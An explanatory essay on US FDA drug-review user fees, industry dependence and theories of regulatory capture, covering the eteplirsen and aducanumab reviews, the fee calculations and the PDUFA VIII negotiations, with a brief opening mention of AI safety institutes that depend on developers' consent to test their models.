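# User fees, sponsor dependence and regulatory capture in drug review, with the parallel in AI safety testing

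## Drug review and the idea of regulatory capture

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which drugs companies may sell in the United States. It bases its decisions largely on evidence the companies produce, and since 1992 the companies have also paid fees toward the cost of review in return for faster answers. Critics have worried ever since that an agency will go easy on the industry that funds it. Others credit the fees with ending delays that kept good medicines from sick people. A similar worry has recently come up in artificial intelligence (AI). Several governments run AI safety institutes, which test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, but they can often test a model only if the company that built it agrees.

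Whether this dependence weakens scrutiny is mostly a question of fact, and researchers have had more than thirty years to study it in drug review. It also depends partly on what people mean by regulatory capture, the usual name for this worry, and they use the term very loosely. When Robert F. Kennedy Jr. became US health secretary in 2025, he promised to reverse decades of industry capture at the health agencies. Later that year, *More of the Same*, from the left-leaning Washington think tank CEPR, accused the FDA under Kennedy of carrying on exactly as before.

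### How the FDA reviews a drug

The company that applies for a drug's approval, known as the sponsor, develops the drug, runs clinical trials and submits the results to the FDA in a new-drug application. Agency scientists then examine the data and may ask for more information or more studies. In a difficult case, the FDA may also consult an advisory committee, a panel of outside experts that discusses the evidence in public and votes on it. The FDA makes the final decision on approval and can go against the committee's vote.

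The FDA rejects new-drug applications fairly often. *Protection without Capture*, by the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter (2004), cites a 1995 estimate by the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, that the agency rejected 40% to 50% of them. *How Have User Fees Affected the FDA?*, by the health economist Mary Olson (2002), counts applications that were eventually approved and finds a higher success rate than that estimate implies. About two thirds succeeded in the years before the fees, and 76% of those for new molecular entities, which are drugs whose active ingredient the FDA had never approved. Olson measures review time from submission to approval, including the months a sponsor spends answering the agency's questions, so a long review does not always mean that the agency was slow.

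One unusually well-documented case shows how these steps can conflict. Herder (2023), in *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency*, reconstructs the review of eteplirsen, Sarepta's drug for some patients with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. In the key trial, eight patients took the drug and four took a placebo for 24 weeks, then all 12 took the drug for another 24. The main measure was the amount of dystrophin, a muscle protein, in biopsies. This is a surrogate endpoint, a laboratory result that stands in for what patients care about, such as walking for longer. The FDA had earlier turned down another drug for the same disease after three randomized trials with 290 patients in total.

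More than a thousand people, many of them patients and relatives pleading for approval, came to the advisory committee's meeting on eteplirsen in April 2016, and the committee split. All the FDA scientific reviewers responsible for the clinical studies opposed approval, as did several senior managers. Janet Woodcock, who ran the agency's drug center, favored it. She argued, among other things, that the drug's sponsor, Sarepta, "needed to be capitalized" and would probably fold without an approval, in which case nobody would learn whether the drug worked. The staff appealed to the commissioner, Robert Califf, who declined to intervene. In September 2016 the FDA granted eteplirsen accelerated approval, which allows a drug for a serious disease to be sold on the basis of a promising surrogate result, generally on condition that the sponsor later confirms the benefit.

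### Two errors and who notices them

A regulator can approve a drug that turns out to harm people, or it can hold back a drug that would have helped them. Henry Miller, a physician who worked at the FDA from 1979 to 1994 and later became one of its best-known critics, calls these Type I and Type II errors, terms borrowed from statistics. Both are bad for the public, but NCPA's *FDA Interest vs Public Interest* reports Miller's argument that they have very different consequences for the regulator. A harmful approval brings attacks in the press and investigations in Congress, while a delay usually brings nothing. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) says the victims of delay lie in an "invisible graveyard". *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* adds that mistaken delays tend not to be corrected, because no identifiable problem turns up to prompt a second look.

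History gives this some support. In the early 1960s the FDA kept thalidomide off the American market. The sedative caused severe birth defects abroad, and the episode helped the agency win wider powers. According to Olson, fear of approving another disastrous drug contributed to long reviews, which averaged about two and a half years between 1980 and 1992.

All three statements of the argument come from opponents of strict regulation, though, and the claim that nobody notices delay seems too strong. Complaints about delay from AIDS activists, other patient groups and drug companies led to the 1992 law. Patients can also fight to keep a drug that has failed. When a follow-up study did not confirm that bevacizumab (Avastin) helped against metastatic breast cancer, the FDA moved to withdraw that use and received over 400 submissions from patients, families and others. One official described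 the episode to Herder as "Armageddon". How hard patients push probably depends a good deal on whether they know about the drug and can organize. People with a common condition who would have done a little better on a medicine they have never heard of will not campaign for it.

A less visible form of the first error is approving a drug that does not work. In June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab for Alzheimer's disease, although according to Herder there was no clinical evidence that it effectively treats the disease. Its initial price was $56,000 a year. A useless drug can expose patients to side effects and draw them away from other treatments. It can also slow trials of better drugs, since doctors are less likely to suggest a trial when a treatment is already on the market. Yet such an approval may be popular, which reverses Miller's asymmetry.

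*Prescription for Error?* (Harvard Magazine, 2008) describes two camps of FDA critics, one that blames drug-company money for unsafe medicines and another that blames the agency's bureaucracy for delays in approving new ones. Carpenter, interviewed in the article, traces the system's flaws to legislation that tried to balance safety against prompt approval, rather than to a greedy industry or an inept regulator.

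### What counts as capture

The economic theory of capture starts with George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). Stigler claimed that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the paper.

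In Stigler's account, an industry can use the state's power to coerce, which no company has, to get subsidies, keep out new rivals, hold back substitute products or fix prices. Barriers to entry are often worth more to the industry than cash subsidies, because subsidies would attract new firms to share them. The public loses more than the industry gains, but the loss is spread so thinly that no single voter has enough reason to find out about it. The industry's stake is large and concentrated enough to be worth organizing for, and worth offering politicians the votes and resources they need.

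As evidence, Stigler compared the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more of them, where roads were better, and where railroads carried freight over longer distances and so faced less competition from trucks. These three factors explained about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks. Stigler conceded that a second analysis, of when states began licensing various occupations, gave much weaker results. Fifty years later, an essay in ProMarket, a magazine on competition and regulation, praised the article but listed overclaiming first among its weaknesses.

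Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, loosened the theory in 1976. Chicago Booth's *Unintended Consequences* explains that in Peltzman's model, rule-makers want political support, which both producers and consumers can supply. They favor one group until favoring it more would lose them as much support from others as it gained. Industry therefore does well but seldom gets everything it wants. Peltzman has since cited drug regulation as a mixed case. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), Peltzman accepts that safety rules can do good on balance and still favor big companies, because the cost of proving that a drug is safe and effective weighs more heavily on small ones.

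Stigler's method has caused more trouble than his theory. He told researchers to infer a regulation's real purpose from who gains by it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that every regulation benefits somebody, so anyone who looks for winners will find them. As an example of how thin the evidence can be, they cite a letter that Richard Olney, a railroad lawyer who soon became US attorney general, wrote to a railroad president in 1892. Olney predicted that the new commission regulating the railroads would come to share the railroads' views. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but it shows only that one interested observer expected capture.

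Their own definition is stricter. Capture occurs when the industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. Anyone alleging it should therefore

- offer an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could overturn,
- show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's, and
- show that the industry acted, and meant to act, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

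Carpenter and Moss admit that requiring intent may leave some real capture undetected. They accept this because they think false diagnoses are much more common than missed cases. Other writers use looser definitions. *The Cost of Capture* (Margetta Morgan and Duffy, 2019), a brief on the drug industry, defines corporate capture as a kind of corruption in which industry has undue influence, "often" at the public's expense. Under that definition, influence could count as capture even if it didn't harm the public.

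Capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense also comes in degrees. Weak capture makes regulation less beneficial but still leaves the public better off than it would be with none. Capture is strong when the public would gain if the government scrapped or replaced the regulation. Capture can also lead to either more regulation or less. The industries Stigler described wanted more, to shut out rivals. Much of the modern complaint is about what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, where companies get rules loosened or enforcement relaxed. Critics who say the FDA approves drugs too readily mostly mean this kind.

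Capture does not require bribes. In a chapter of the same book, James Kwak describes cultural capture, in which regulators who deal with an industry every day adopt its assumptions and vocabulary until they can hardly see a problem any other way, and may not know this has happened. Carpenter and Moss take the idea seriously but hold it to the same standard, so a change of outlook counts as capture only if it harmed the public and companies deliberately set out to produce it. Requiring intent seems a little awkward for Kwak's idea. If reviewers drift toward a sponsor's view simply because they spend their days with its staff, patients bear the same risk whether or not anyone at the company planned it.

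### Favoring some companies without capture

Among drugs approved from 1990 to 1992, before user fees took effect, Olson found that the FDA was faster to review those from companies that were larger or had more experience with the agency. By Stigler's method this is evidence of capture, but Carpenter's 2004 paper shows mathematically why it need not be.

Carpenter imagines an agency that cares about its reputation for protecting patients and has to decide when to stop studying a drug and approve it. The drug has some unknown danger μ, the rate at which it harms the people who take it. By time t, the harm seen in trials is

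X(t) = μt + σz(t),

where z(t) is random noise with mean zero and variance t, and σ sets how noisy the trials are. The agency starts with a guess m about the danger, held with variance s, and revises it as results arrive. Its estimate at time t is

(m/s + X(t)/σ²) / (1/s + t/σ²),

a weighted average in which the data gradually outweigh the first guess. Approval brings the agency a benefit, since it satisfies patients who want treatment, but approving a dangerous drug damages its reputation and is hard to undo. Waiting buys information. The agency therefore does not approve as soon as the drug looks worth its risks. It waits until the estimated danger is lower still, and this extra margin shrinks as the agency becomes surer of its estimate.

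In the model, established companies have two advantages, even though no company has any political influence. First, the agency knows more about a company that has submitted many drugs, so it has less to learn by waiting and tends to approve that company's drugs sooner. This can hold even for a company whose safety record is somewhat below average. Second, the first company to bring out a drug for a disease has an advantage, and larger companies can often afford to be first. Patients with no treatment press hard for one, but the pressure drops once they have it, so later drugs wait longer for approval even when they are better.

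Carpenter suggests ways to tell this account from capture. If familiarity explains larger companies' advantage, that advantage should shrink or disappear once researchers control for how many drugs a company has submitted before. The first drug's head start should also depend on how well patients are organized, whereas a capture theorist would expect it to depend on how well producers are. The model makes a large simplification by taking the flow of applications as given, when companies decide what to submit partly by guessing what the FDA will accept.

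An agency can guard its reputation without being careful. Its reputation depends on several groups, which Carpenter calls audiences. *Drug Kingpin*, an *Issues in Science and Technology* review of his later book on the FDA, lists Congress, the courts, the media, the public and the industry among them. In *Conflicting interpretations and FDA reputation*, Maor and Shoenfeld (2024) argue that the agency concentrates on quick approval, where public attention and industry demand are strongest, and neglects what happens afterwards. Their case is breast implants, which are medical devices rather than drugs. Of the follow-up studies that the FDA ordered in 2006, four were still running in October 2024 and another four had ended early. On this account, concern for reputation and industry money can encourage the same behaviour, and an outsider would struggle to tell which was responsible.

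### Three questions for any suspected pressure

Applying Carpenter and Moss's standard to drug review means asking whether a given pressure changes the agency's decisions, whether those changes harm the public, and whether industry influence caused them. The last test is slightly looser than their wording because it requires influence but not proven intent. It can therefore include Kwak's reviewers, who may have absorbed the industry's outlook without anyone planning it.

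An agency could approve more bad drugs without lowering its standards, simply because companies had begun to submit more of them. In *Regulatory Error with Endogenous Agendas*, Carpenter and Ting (2007) stress that a regulator's error rate depends on what companies submit, and that companies decide what to submit by anticipating what the regulator will do. Measuring harm also requires counting the errors of both approving bad drugs and delaying good ones. Faster approval might let through some dangerous drugs but also save people who would have died waiting, so a study that counts only the dangerous drugs has not measured the full effect on the public.

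Most accusations of regulatory capture offer too little evidence that industry influence, rather than something else, caused the agency's decision. Overworked staff may miss problems regardless of who pays them. Patients may want the drug approved as much as the sponsor does. Politicians may pressure the agency for their own reasons, and the Petrie-Flom Center's *Worst of Both Worlds* (2026) argues that the FDA now suffers from both political dysfunction and industry influence.

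Eteplirsen shows how much a single case can establish about regulatory capture. Woodcock's backing plainly changed the decision, since the reviewers under her would have rejected the drug. No one could know at the time whether the decision hurt patients, because a trial of 12 people could not settle whether the drug worked. Her concern for Sarepta's finances looks like industry influence, but she had also met repeatedly during the review with patient groups, who wanted the same outcome as the company.

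## How user fees pay for drug review

Before fiscal year 1993, taxpayers paid for the FDA's review of new drugs. Drug companies now cover more than three quarters of the cost under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA), which Congress passed in 1992 and has renewed every five years since. Whether this gives a company influence over the reviewers of its drug depends partly on when it owes the fee and whether the FDA would lose the fee by rejecting the drug.

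### Why Congress let the FDA charge fees

The median FDA drug review took 29 months in 1987. The agency blamed a shortage of scientists and said Congress had not given it enough money to hire more, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act* (2008). The FDA estimated that each month of delay cost a manufacturer $10 million. Review times also varied a lot between types of drug, which made it hard for companies to plan.

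Patients also put pressure on the FDA. When AIDS activists protested there in 1988, AZT was the only successful treatment for the disease. In response, the agency gave AIDS drugs priority and let people with life-threatening illnesses try experimental ones, but it had approved only two more AIDS drugs by 1992. According to *Ten Things You Need to Know About the FDA User Fee Reauthorizations*, by the centrist think tank Third Way, the activists then sought more money for the agency so that it could work faster.

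*User Fees to Fund Faster Reviews* (Henkel, 1995), an article in the FDA's magazine, traces the idea of charging companies for drug review to 1971, when the General Accounting Office recommended it. The FDA's parent department rejected the proposal after considering, among other things, whether fees would burden small firms or raise prices. The idea came back in 1982 and failed again.

Drug companies had generally opposed fees because they suspected the money would go to the Treasury to reduce the federal debt. They accepted fees in 1992 on three conditions, according to the biotechnology trade group BIO (2026): the fees had to be reasonable, all the revenue had to go toward improving review, and the FDA had to commit to reforming the process and meeting review targets. Under the law, fees were also meant to add to public funding, not replace it. The FDA and the industry reached agreement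 by August 10, and President George H. W. Bush signed the bill on October 29.

The first application fee was about $100,000, only 1% of what the FDA thought a one-month delay cost drug companies. The agency planned to use the fees to hire about 600 reviewers and support staff by 1997.

### From the revenue target to the application fee

The FDA sets its user fees by taking the total it needs to raise in a year and dividing it among the companies it expects to pay, rather than billing each company for the cost of reviewing its drug. Until 2017, a third of the total came from applications, a third from factories and a third from products already on sale. Now 20% comes from application fees and 80% from annual program fees. Companies pay a program fee for each eligible prescription drug they market, up to five program fees per approved application.

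The yearly program fees make the FDA's income steadier, because the number of applications fluctuates. According to the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*, application fees in fiscal 2024 brought in 25% less than the agency had expected, but program fees brought in 6% more, and the total came within about 0.1% of its target.

The calculation for fiscal 2026, which ran from October 2025 through September 2026, is set out in the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Rates for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025):

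| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Base revenue | $1,434,377,467 |
| Inflation, at 5.0313% | $72,167,833 |
| Hiring and keeping staff | $4,000,000 |
| Change in workload | $0 |
| New posts under PDUFA VII | $4,864,860 |
| Change to the reserve | $0 |
| Other costs of PDUFA VII projects | $40,627,674 |
| **Target, to the nearest thousand** | **$1,556,038,000** |

The inflation rate is a weighted average. The FDA's pay and benefits per full-time post had risen by an average of 5.4494% a year, and pay made up 62.9725% of the program's costs. Consumer prices in the Washington area had risen by 4.3202% a year, and the FDA applied that rate to the other 37.0275%:

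(5.4494% × 0.629725) + (4.3202% × 0.370275) = 5.0313%.

For the workload step, the FDA forecasts how many applications, meetings and other submissions it will handle and how many staff it will need. Managers then check whether the agency could put more money to use. For 2026 they decided that expected revenue would cover any extra staff, so they added nothing. In fiscal 2024 this step added almost $24 million.

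The reserve is money left over from earlier years. The FDA has to raise fees if the reserve would cover less than 10 weeks of work, and lower them if it would cover more than 14. The agency expected to start fiscal 2026 with enough for 10.28 weeks, so it made neither adjustment.

Application fees had to supply 20% of the target, or $311,207,600. To estimate how many companies would pay, the FDA took the average for the previous ten years, counting an application that needs no new clinical data as half an application. The average was 66.469, so

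$311,207,600 ÷ 66.469 ≈ $4.68 million.

The fee was $4,682,003 for an application with clinical data and half that for one without. The other 80% of the revenue target was divided among an estimated 2,815 program fees, or $442,213 per product.

The FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* page lists an application fee of $4,600,753 and a program fee of $416,857 for fiscal 2027. Both are lower than the year before, even though base revenue rose by almost 6%, to $1,515,410,160, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*. The new base is the 2026 revenue target minus the money for special projects, so only the increases for inflation and new posts carry over into every later year.

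Many companies pay no application fee. A drug for a rare disease is usually exempt, and a small business can get a waiver for its first application. The FDA can also waive a fee to protect public health, or when the fee would be a serious barrier to innovation. In fiscal 2025 the agency received the equivalent of 68 full applications with fees and about 51 without, 39 of them for rare-disease drugs. In 2022 applications without fees outnumbered those with fees by 75.5 to about 45.

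Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, said in July 2025 that he wanted lower fees, partly to help small companies and individual inventors. Since a small company's first application can already be free, a general cut would probably help larger firms more.

### How much of the cost companies cover

User fees paid for 7% of the program in 1993 and 78% in 2024, according to the figures FDA officials usually give (Eglovitch, 2025, *Makary suggests lower PDUFA fees as reauthorization process begins*). In fiscal 2025 they paid for 77%, or $1.36 billion out of $1.76 billion. These percentages cover only what the law calls the "process for the review of human drug applications", which now includes some work before a company applies and some after approval.

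Other figures can look contradictory because they are shares of different budgets. In fiscal 2025, user fees made up $3.3 billion of the FDA's $6.9 billion budget, or just under half, according to BioSpace's *Threat to FDA User Fees Program Could Set US Back 35 Years*. Those fees include payments from other industries, such as medical devices, and the budget also covers food and other products. Figures near 70% generally refer to the FDA's human drugs budget, which is smaller than the whole budget but covers more than new drug review. It includes work on generic drugs, for example, which has had its own fees since 2012.

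The choice of budget also made a large difference in 2008. The Congressional Research Service calculated that user fees supplied 24% of the whole FDA budget that year, 48% of the human drugs budget, and 58% of the part of that budget spent on drugs not yet on the market. The program share seems the most useful for judging pressure on the people who review new drugs, since it covers the work they do.

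Fees came to cover most of the cost because they grew while public funding barely did. In constant 2000 dollars, Congress gave the human drugs program $233 million in 1992 and $265 million in 2007. By 2007, fees were adding $192 million. Public money paid for 2,390 full-time posts in the program in 1992 but 1,772 in 2007, when fees paid for another 1,143.

The law partly protects public funding. The FDA can collect and spend fees only if Congress specifies the amount in a spending act. The agency's overall public funding and its public spending on drug review must also each be at least what they were in 1997, adjusted for inflation. The *Primer* from American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, describes this as a guardrail that stops fees from replacing taxpayers' money.

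These floors are fairly low. In fiscal 2025 the floor for the whole agency was $1.59 billion and Congress provided $3.52 billion, so Congress could have cut the FDA's public funding by more than half and still met the floor. The floor for drug review was $288 million, and the FDA spent $399 million. Because both floors rise only with inflation, the companies' share can grow as the program grows.

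The rule may also have left less money for the FDA's other work. If public spending on drug review fell below the floor, the agency would also lose the fees, so it had to protect that spending first. Critics told Congress that other programs suffered as a result, including the review of generic drugs.

Regulators in Europe, Britain, Australia and Japan also charge drug companies, and they get most of their money from industry fees. Their percentages usually cover a whole agency, so comparing them with the FDA's 77% would be misleading. *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* (Lau and Seifert, 2025) explains that the European Medicines Agency reviews a drug and makes a recommendation, but the European Commission decides whether to authorize it.

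### What the fees could not pay for

At first, the FDA could spend fees only on reviewing applications, from submission to decision, because the companies had insisted that their money go toward review. This left the FDA with no new money to track what happened to patients who took the drugs it was now approving faster.

Congress expanded what the fees could pay for in stages. Starting in 1997, they could pay for FDA meetings with a company once it began testing a drug in people. The 2002 renewal let the FDA use them to monitor the safety of newly approved drugs, but for no more than three years. In 2007 Congress removed the time limit and added $225 million in fees for drug safety over five years.

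The National Academies' *Resources for the Drug Safety System*, written by an expert committee before the 2007 renewal, reports that the number of fee-funded posts for reviewing new drugs rose from 600 to 1,320 between 1996 and 2004. Over the same period, staffing in the office responsible for the safety of drugs already on sale rose from 52 to 90. The committee accepted review targets in principle and was more concerned about the restrictions on how the FDA could spend the fees. It wanted taxpayers to fund the extra safety work or, if that failed, Congress to loosen the restrictions considerably.

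This imbalance is perhaps the clearest effect of industry money on the FDA, and it didn't require anyone to review a drug leniently. The companies had asked for limits on spending, which restricted what the agency could do. It is harder to say whether patients were harmed as a result. Public funding for the drugs program had been almost flat, so the FDA might have had no more money for safety without the fees.

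The fees still can't pay for checking the advertising of drugs already on the market, or for most enforcement after approval. They can pay for collecting reports of side effects and for making companies carry out required follow-up studies. In fiscal 2025, $10 million of the fees went to Sentinel, the FDA's system for tracking the safety of products in use.

### Whether the fees buy approval

A company owes the application fee when it applies, and the FDA keeps the money if it rejects the drug, so the payment rules don't support the simplest accusation against the program, that companies pay the FDA to approve their drugs. The FDA refunds 75% of the fee if it refuses to accept the application for review, or if the company withdraws the application before the FDA accepts it. A company can usually resubmit a rejected application without paying again.

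In the program's early years, companies paid half the fee when they applied and the other half when the FDA sent its response. That gave the agency some reason to respond, but the second half was due whether it approved the drug or listed what was wrong with it.

Companies pay program fees only for approved drugs, so an approval can add a fee of $442,213 a year at 2026 rates. This mostly lowers the fee for other products, because the FDA sets its revenue target first and then divides it by the number of products. Even if the FDA kept the whole amount, it would be about 0.03% of the year's target. A single application fee is about 0.3%. Sums this small seem unlikely to sway a decision, particularly as they go into a common pool and not to the team reviewing the drug.

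The FDA depends much more on the industry as a whole. *FDA Depends on Industry Funding*, by the government watchdog group POGO, quotes Theresa Mullin, who led the agency's negotiators, as saying that a fee is meant to benefit those who pay it more than the general public. She was referring to a faster and better review process, but that is still an odd purpose for fees that supply most of a health regulator's drug-review budget.

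As early as 2000, an official at the industry's trade association also worried that the public would think the industry was paying for review and running the program.

Some staff at the FDA's drug center told the National Academies committee that the source of their salaries made no difference to their daily work. Others knew that people would lose their jobs if companies turned against the fees and Congress didn't make up the money. Managers said any responsible agency should have targets for review times. These interviews are evidence that some reviewers felt dependent on the industry, but not that any of them approved a drug because of it. The committee thought the FDA would risk a backlash if it repeatedly missed these targets, which gives the agency more reason to decide quickly than to approve a drug.

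### What would happen if the law lapsed

The FDA's authority to collect the fees expires every five years, next at the end of September 2027. If that authority lapsed, the agency could draw on its reserve, which had about $335 million available at the end of fiscal 2025, enough for roughly 11.5 weeks. After that, it would have to find other money for thousands of staff or let many of them go.

This nearly happened in 2022, when the renewal bill stalled in the Senate. Two senior House members, one from each party, warned in July that the FDA would have to furlough thousands of workers, as Nextgov's *Thousands of FDA employees could face furloughs or RIFs* (2022) reports. By law, the agency must give fee-funded staff 60 days' notice of possible layoffs, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. The FDA would normally have sent the notices on August 1. It planned to wait until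 early September because unspent fees might cover a few more weeks, according to Citeline's *US FDA User Fees*. President Biden signed the renewal on September 30, the last day.

A lapse would also hurt companies by ending the FDA's obligation to meet the agreed review times, according to Pharmaceutical Executive's *FDA in Limbo as User Fee Renewal Stuck on Capitol Hill*. Citeline's *Don't Expect Abandonment Of US FDA User Fee Programs If They Sunset* reports that people in the industry expected the agency to keep using its target dates anyway. With far fewer reviewers, though, it would presumably miss many of them.

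A government shutdown has a different effect, because the fee law is still in force but Congress has not passed that year's spending act. When one began on October 1, 2025, the FDA could not accept new applications that required a fee, but it could continue much of its existing work, partly with fees left over from earlier years. The agency expected to keep about 86% of its staff, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' guide *What an FY 2026 federal government shutdown will mean for FDA*.

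The FDA's money was at risk in both 2022 and 2025 because Congress could not agree, not because companies had threatened to withhold it. Companies have good reason to want the fees to continue. The 2026 application fee of $4.68 million was less than half what the FDA thought one month's delay cost a manufacturer in the early 1990s, even before adjusting for inflation. Companies' leverage comes mainly from the expiry date, because every five years the FDA needs a new law with terms the industry will accept.

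## How the FDA and industry negotiate the program's terms

Work on those terms starts more than two years before the law expires. The FDA negotiates in private with the drug industry's trade groups, and they draft a commitment letter listing the review goals the agency accepts for the next five years. In May 2026, the two sides finished negotiating PDUFA VIII, which would replace the current PDUFA VII.

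### The calendar for PDUFA VIII

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 14, 2025 | Public kickoff meeting |
| November 4, 2025 | First sessions with industry |
| May 15, 2026 | Last session with industry |
| August 14, 2026 | FDA publishes the draft letter for comment |
| September 16, 2026 | Public meeting on the draft |
| October 16, 2026 | Comments close |
| January 15, 2027 | Deadline for sending the proposal to Congress |
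| September 30, 2027 | Current law expires |

The FDA and industry negotiated over 127 sessions, according to *BIO 2026* (Orelli, 2026). The FDA's *PDUFA VIII* page lists a steering committee that oversaw separate groups on review before approval, safety after approval, manufacturing, finance and nonprescription drugs. The law also requires the FDA to consult patients, consumers, doctors and academic experts, and an FDA notice (2025) invited them to sign up. The agency held seven meetings with them. The seventh lasted half an hour and took place five days after the talks with industry ended.

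Ten FDA staff and seven industry negotiators attended a finance session on February 5, 2026, according to the FDA's minutes. Four of the seven worked for drug companies (Alkermes, Bayer, Eli Lilly and Vertex), and the other three worked for BIO or PhRMA, the trade group for large drug manufacturers. A third trade group, for makers of nonprescription medicines, also attended the final steering committee session.

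The steering committee included people from Pfizer and Amgen, as well as Mary Thanh Hai, who directs the FDA's Office of New Drugs. The companies were therefore bargaining with an official whose office reviews their products.

### What the two sides bargained over

The Trump administration wanted the fees to encourage companies to test drugs in the United States. The FDA initially sought a $10 million penalty for companies that first tested a drug in people abroad. By April 2026 industry had persuaded it to instead offer a discount of about $2 million to companies that first tested in the United States, according to BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026). The FDA now proposes to halve the application fee if the application includes data from at least one American phase 1 trial, the earliest stage of testing in people, that began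 after October 1, 2027. Other companies would presumably pay for the discount, since it would not lower the FDA's revenue target.

The FDA's proposal includes a charge that industry rejected during the negotiations. Companies now keep the rare-disease exemption from the application fee even if they later ask to sell the drug for a common condition as well. The proposal would charge them half the full application fee for the first such request. At the February 5 session, industry had said it "cannot accept" the idea, citing its interest in encouraging work on rare diseases and what it had heard from patient and consumer groups.

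Industry also wanted to limit how fast the fees could grow by capping the yearly workload adjustment, but the FDA said the proposed cap was too low. The two sides also discussed an outside study of the agency's efficiency. According to minutes from March 3, industry proposed that if the FDA declined to make a fee adjustment the study recommended, it should lose its workload adjustment for the following year. According to Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026), the final proposal limits the workload adjustment, but the FDA would still decide how to respond to the study and would have to publish its reasons.

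The FDA and industry also disagreed about the size of the agency's reserve. Industry asked for a range of 9 to 11 weeks of spending, while the FDA preferred 10 to 12. The proposal would lower the current limit of 14 weeks, which helps to keep fees down but leaves the agency with less money to draw on if the law lapses.

The proposal would cut the program's base revenue by about $48.3 million, roughly 3% of the fiscal 2027 figure. The FDA expects to save about $56 million through administrative efficiencies and add about $7.8 million for new positions. Hobbs (2026), in *Watchdog Wednesday*, describes it as the first deal in thirty years to shrink in length, cost and hiring. This doesn't fit well with the idea that companies pay the fees to gain influence, although they could easily want both lower fees and favorable terms.

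### What the draft keeps and adds

The main review goals would stay the same as under PDUFA VII, according to *PDUFA VIII* (Eglovitch, 2026). One notable change would apply when inspectors find problems at a factory that could block approval. The company could ask for a meeting about how to fix them, and the FDA could then extend its goal date for acting on the application by three months, but only once per application.

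The extension is an alternative to sending a complete response letter, which tells the company why the FDA cannot approve the drug yet and usually leads to another round of review. It would benefit a company with a good drug and a fixable factory problem, as well as the patients who need the drug.

Most of the other additions give companies more contact with the agency or fuller explanations from it. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) describes new meetings about factories, held three to six months before a company applies. Companies could also ask the FDA to prioritize its review of the plan for a pivotal trial, the main trial meant to show that a drug works. The FDA would have to give a specific reason for answering in writing when a company requests certain kinds of face-to-face meeting.

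The draft also commits the FDA to hiring an outside assessor to study first rounds of review and recommend ways to reduce avoidable complete response letters, missed goal dates and extensions. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports this in *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026), arguing that too many complete response letters go to companies whose drugs turn out to be approvable. It says factory problems are a leading cause of these letters, even when the trial results are strong.

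Catching those problems earlier wouldn't lower the standard of evidence. But the agency might come to treat any refusal as a failure of the process, including refusals that protect patients. When the FDA presented the agreement to patient and consumer groups on April 20, 2026, participants asked whether it was aiming for a particular percentage of complete response letters. Some also complained that the agreement had no measures of whether the fees were bringing patients safer drugs faster. According to the FDA's minutes, the agency replied that the changes mostly refined existing practice and would improve efficiency without compromising safety or efficacy standards.

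### Patients and consumers in the process

The agreement sets up twice-yearly technical meetings between the FDA and industry on the Sentinel safety-tracking system. Several participants at the April meeting also objected that independent researchers could not attend those sessions, even though the drugs under discussion were already on the market.

It is hard to tell how much the public meetings affect the final deal. Ziaks, Koda and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing public participation in Prescription Drug User Fee Act reauthorization, 2010–2021*, studied the minutes of 22 meetings held before the last three renewals. Patient and disease groups made up 42% to 60% of the organizations registered in each round. Only seven general consumer groups registered each time. The researchers also checked the websites of people and organizations that attended the most recent round and found that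 45 of 54 (83%) had ties to the drug industry.

These ties could be financial relationships, leadership roles or collaborations, and the study did not test whether people with ties asked for different things from people without them. Regulatory flexibility was the most common topic, discussed at 18 of the 22 meetings. Safety monitoring after approval came up at 14 and speed at 11. These counts are weak evidence of what the groups wanted, since FDA staff suggested some of the topics and the minutes give few details of what each person said.

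Ziaks and colleagues describe the meetings as mainly listening sessions built around FDA presentations. Three of the study's five authors attended the April 2026 meeting, so they know the process well but are not detached from it.

The FDA tells industry's negotiators about these meetings, and it put summaries on the steering committee's agenda in December 2025 and February 2026. In the dispute over rare-disease drugs, industry then cited the groups' views to support its own position. The groups were not necessarily speaking for industry, since people with a rare disease have good reason to oppose anything that might discourage research on it, whoever funds their organization. AIDS activists were demanding faster review before the fees existed.

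Similar ties exist among the patient and consumer representatives who sit on FDA advisory committees. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) examined 234 meetings between 2013 and 2022 at which committees voted. It searched for each representative's active roles in advocacy groups, then checked whether drug companies had funded those groups in the same year. At 38% of the meetings, at least one representative was active in a group that drug companies funded. At 11%, the money came from the sponsor of the drug under review.

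The true figures are probably higher, because Kanter and Mankowitz counted a group as having no industry funding when they could not identify its donors. But the money went to the groups, not to the representatives, and the study did not examine how the representatives voted. Each meeting usually has only one patient and one consumer representative, but their votes could matter when a committee is closely divided. At least 60% of committee votes are not unanimous.

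The FDA considers active involvement in a sponsor-funded group an "appearance issue", which is less serious than a formal conflict of interest. It can issue a waiver that lets the person take part, but it has never published these waivers. Representatives often did not disclose these ties at the meetings either, so the public had little chance of learning about them.

Neither study can separate industry influence from patients' own wishes. Comparing funded and unfunded patient groups for the same disease would come closer, particularly if some groups changed their position after a company started or stopped funding them.

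### Other changes that travel with the renewal

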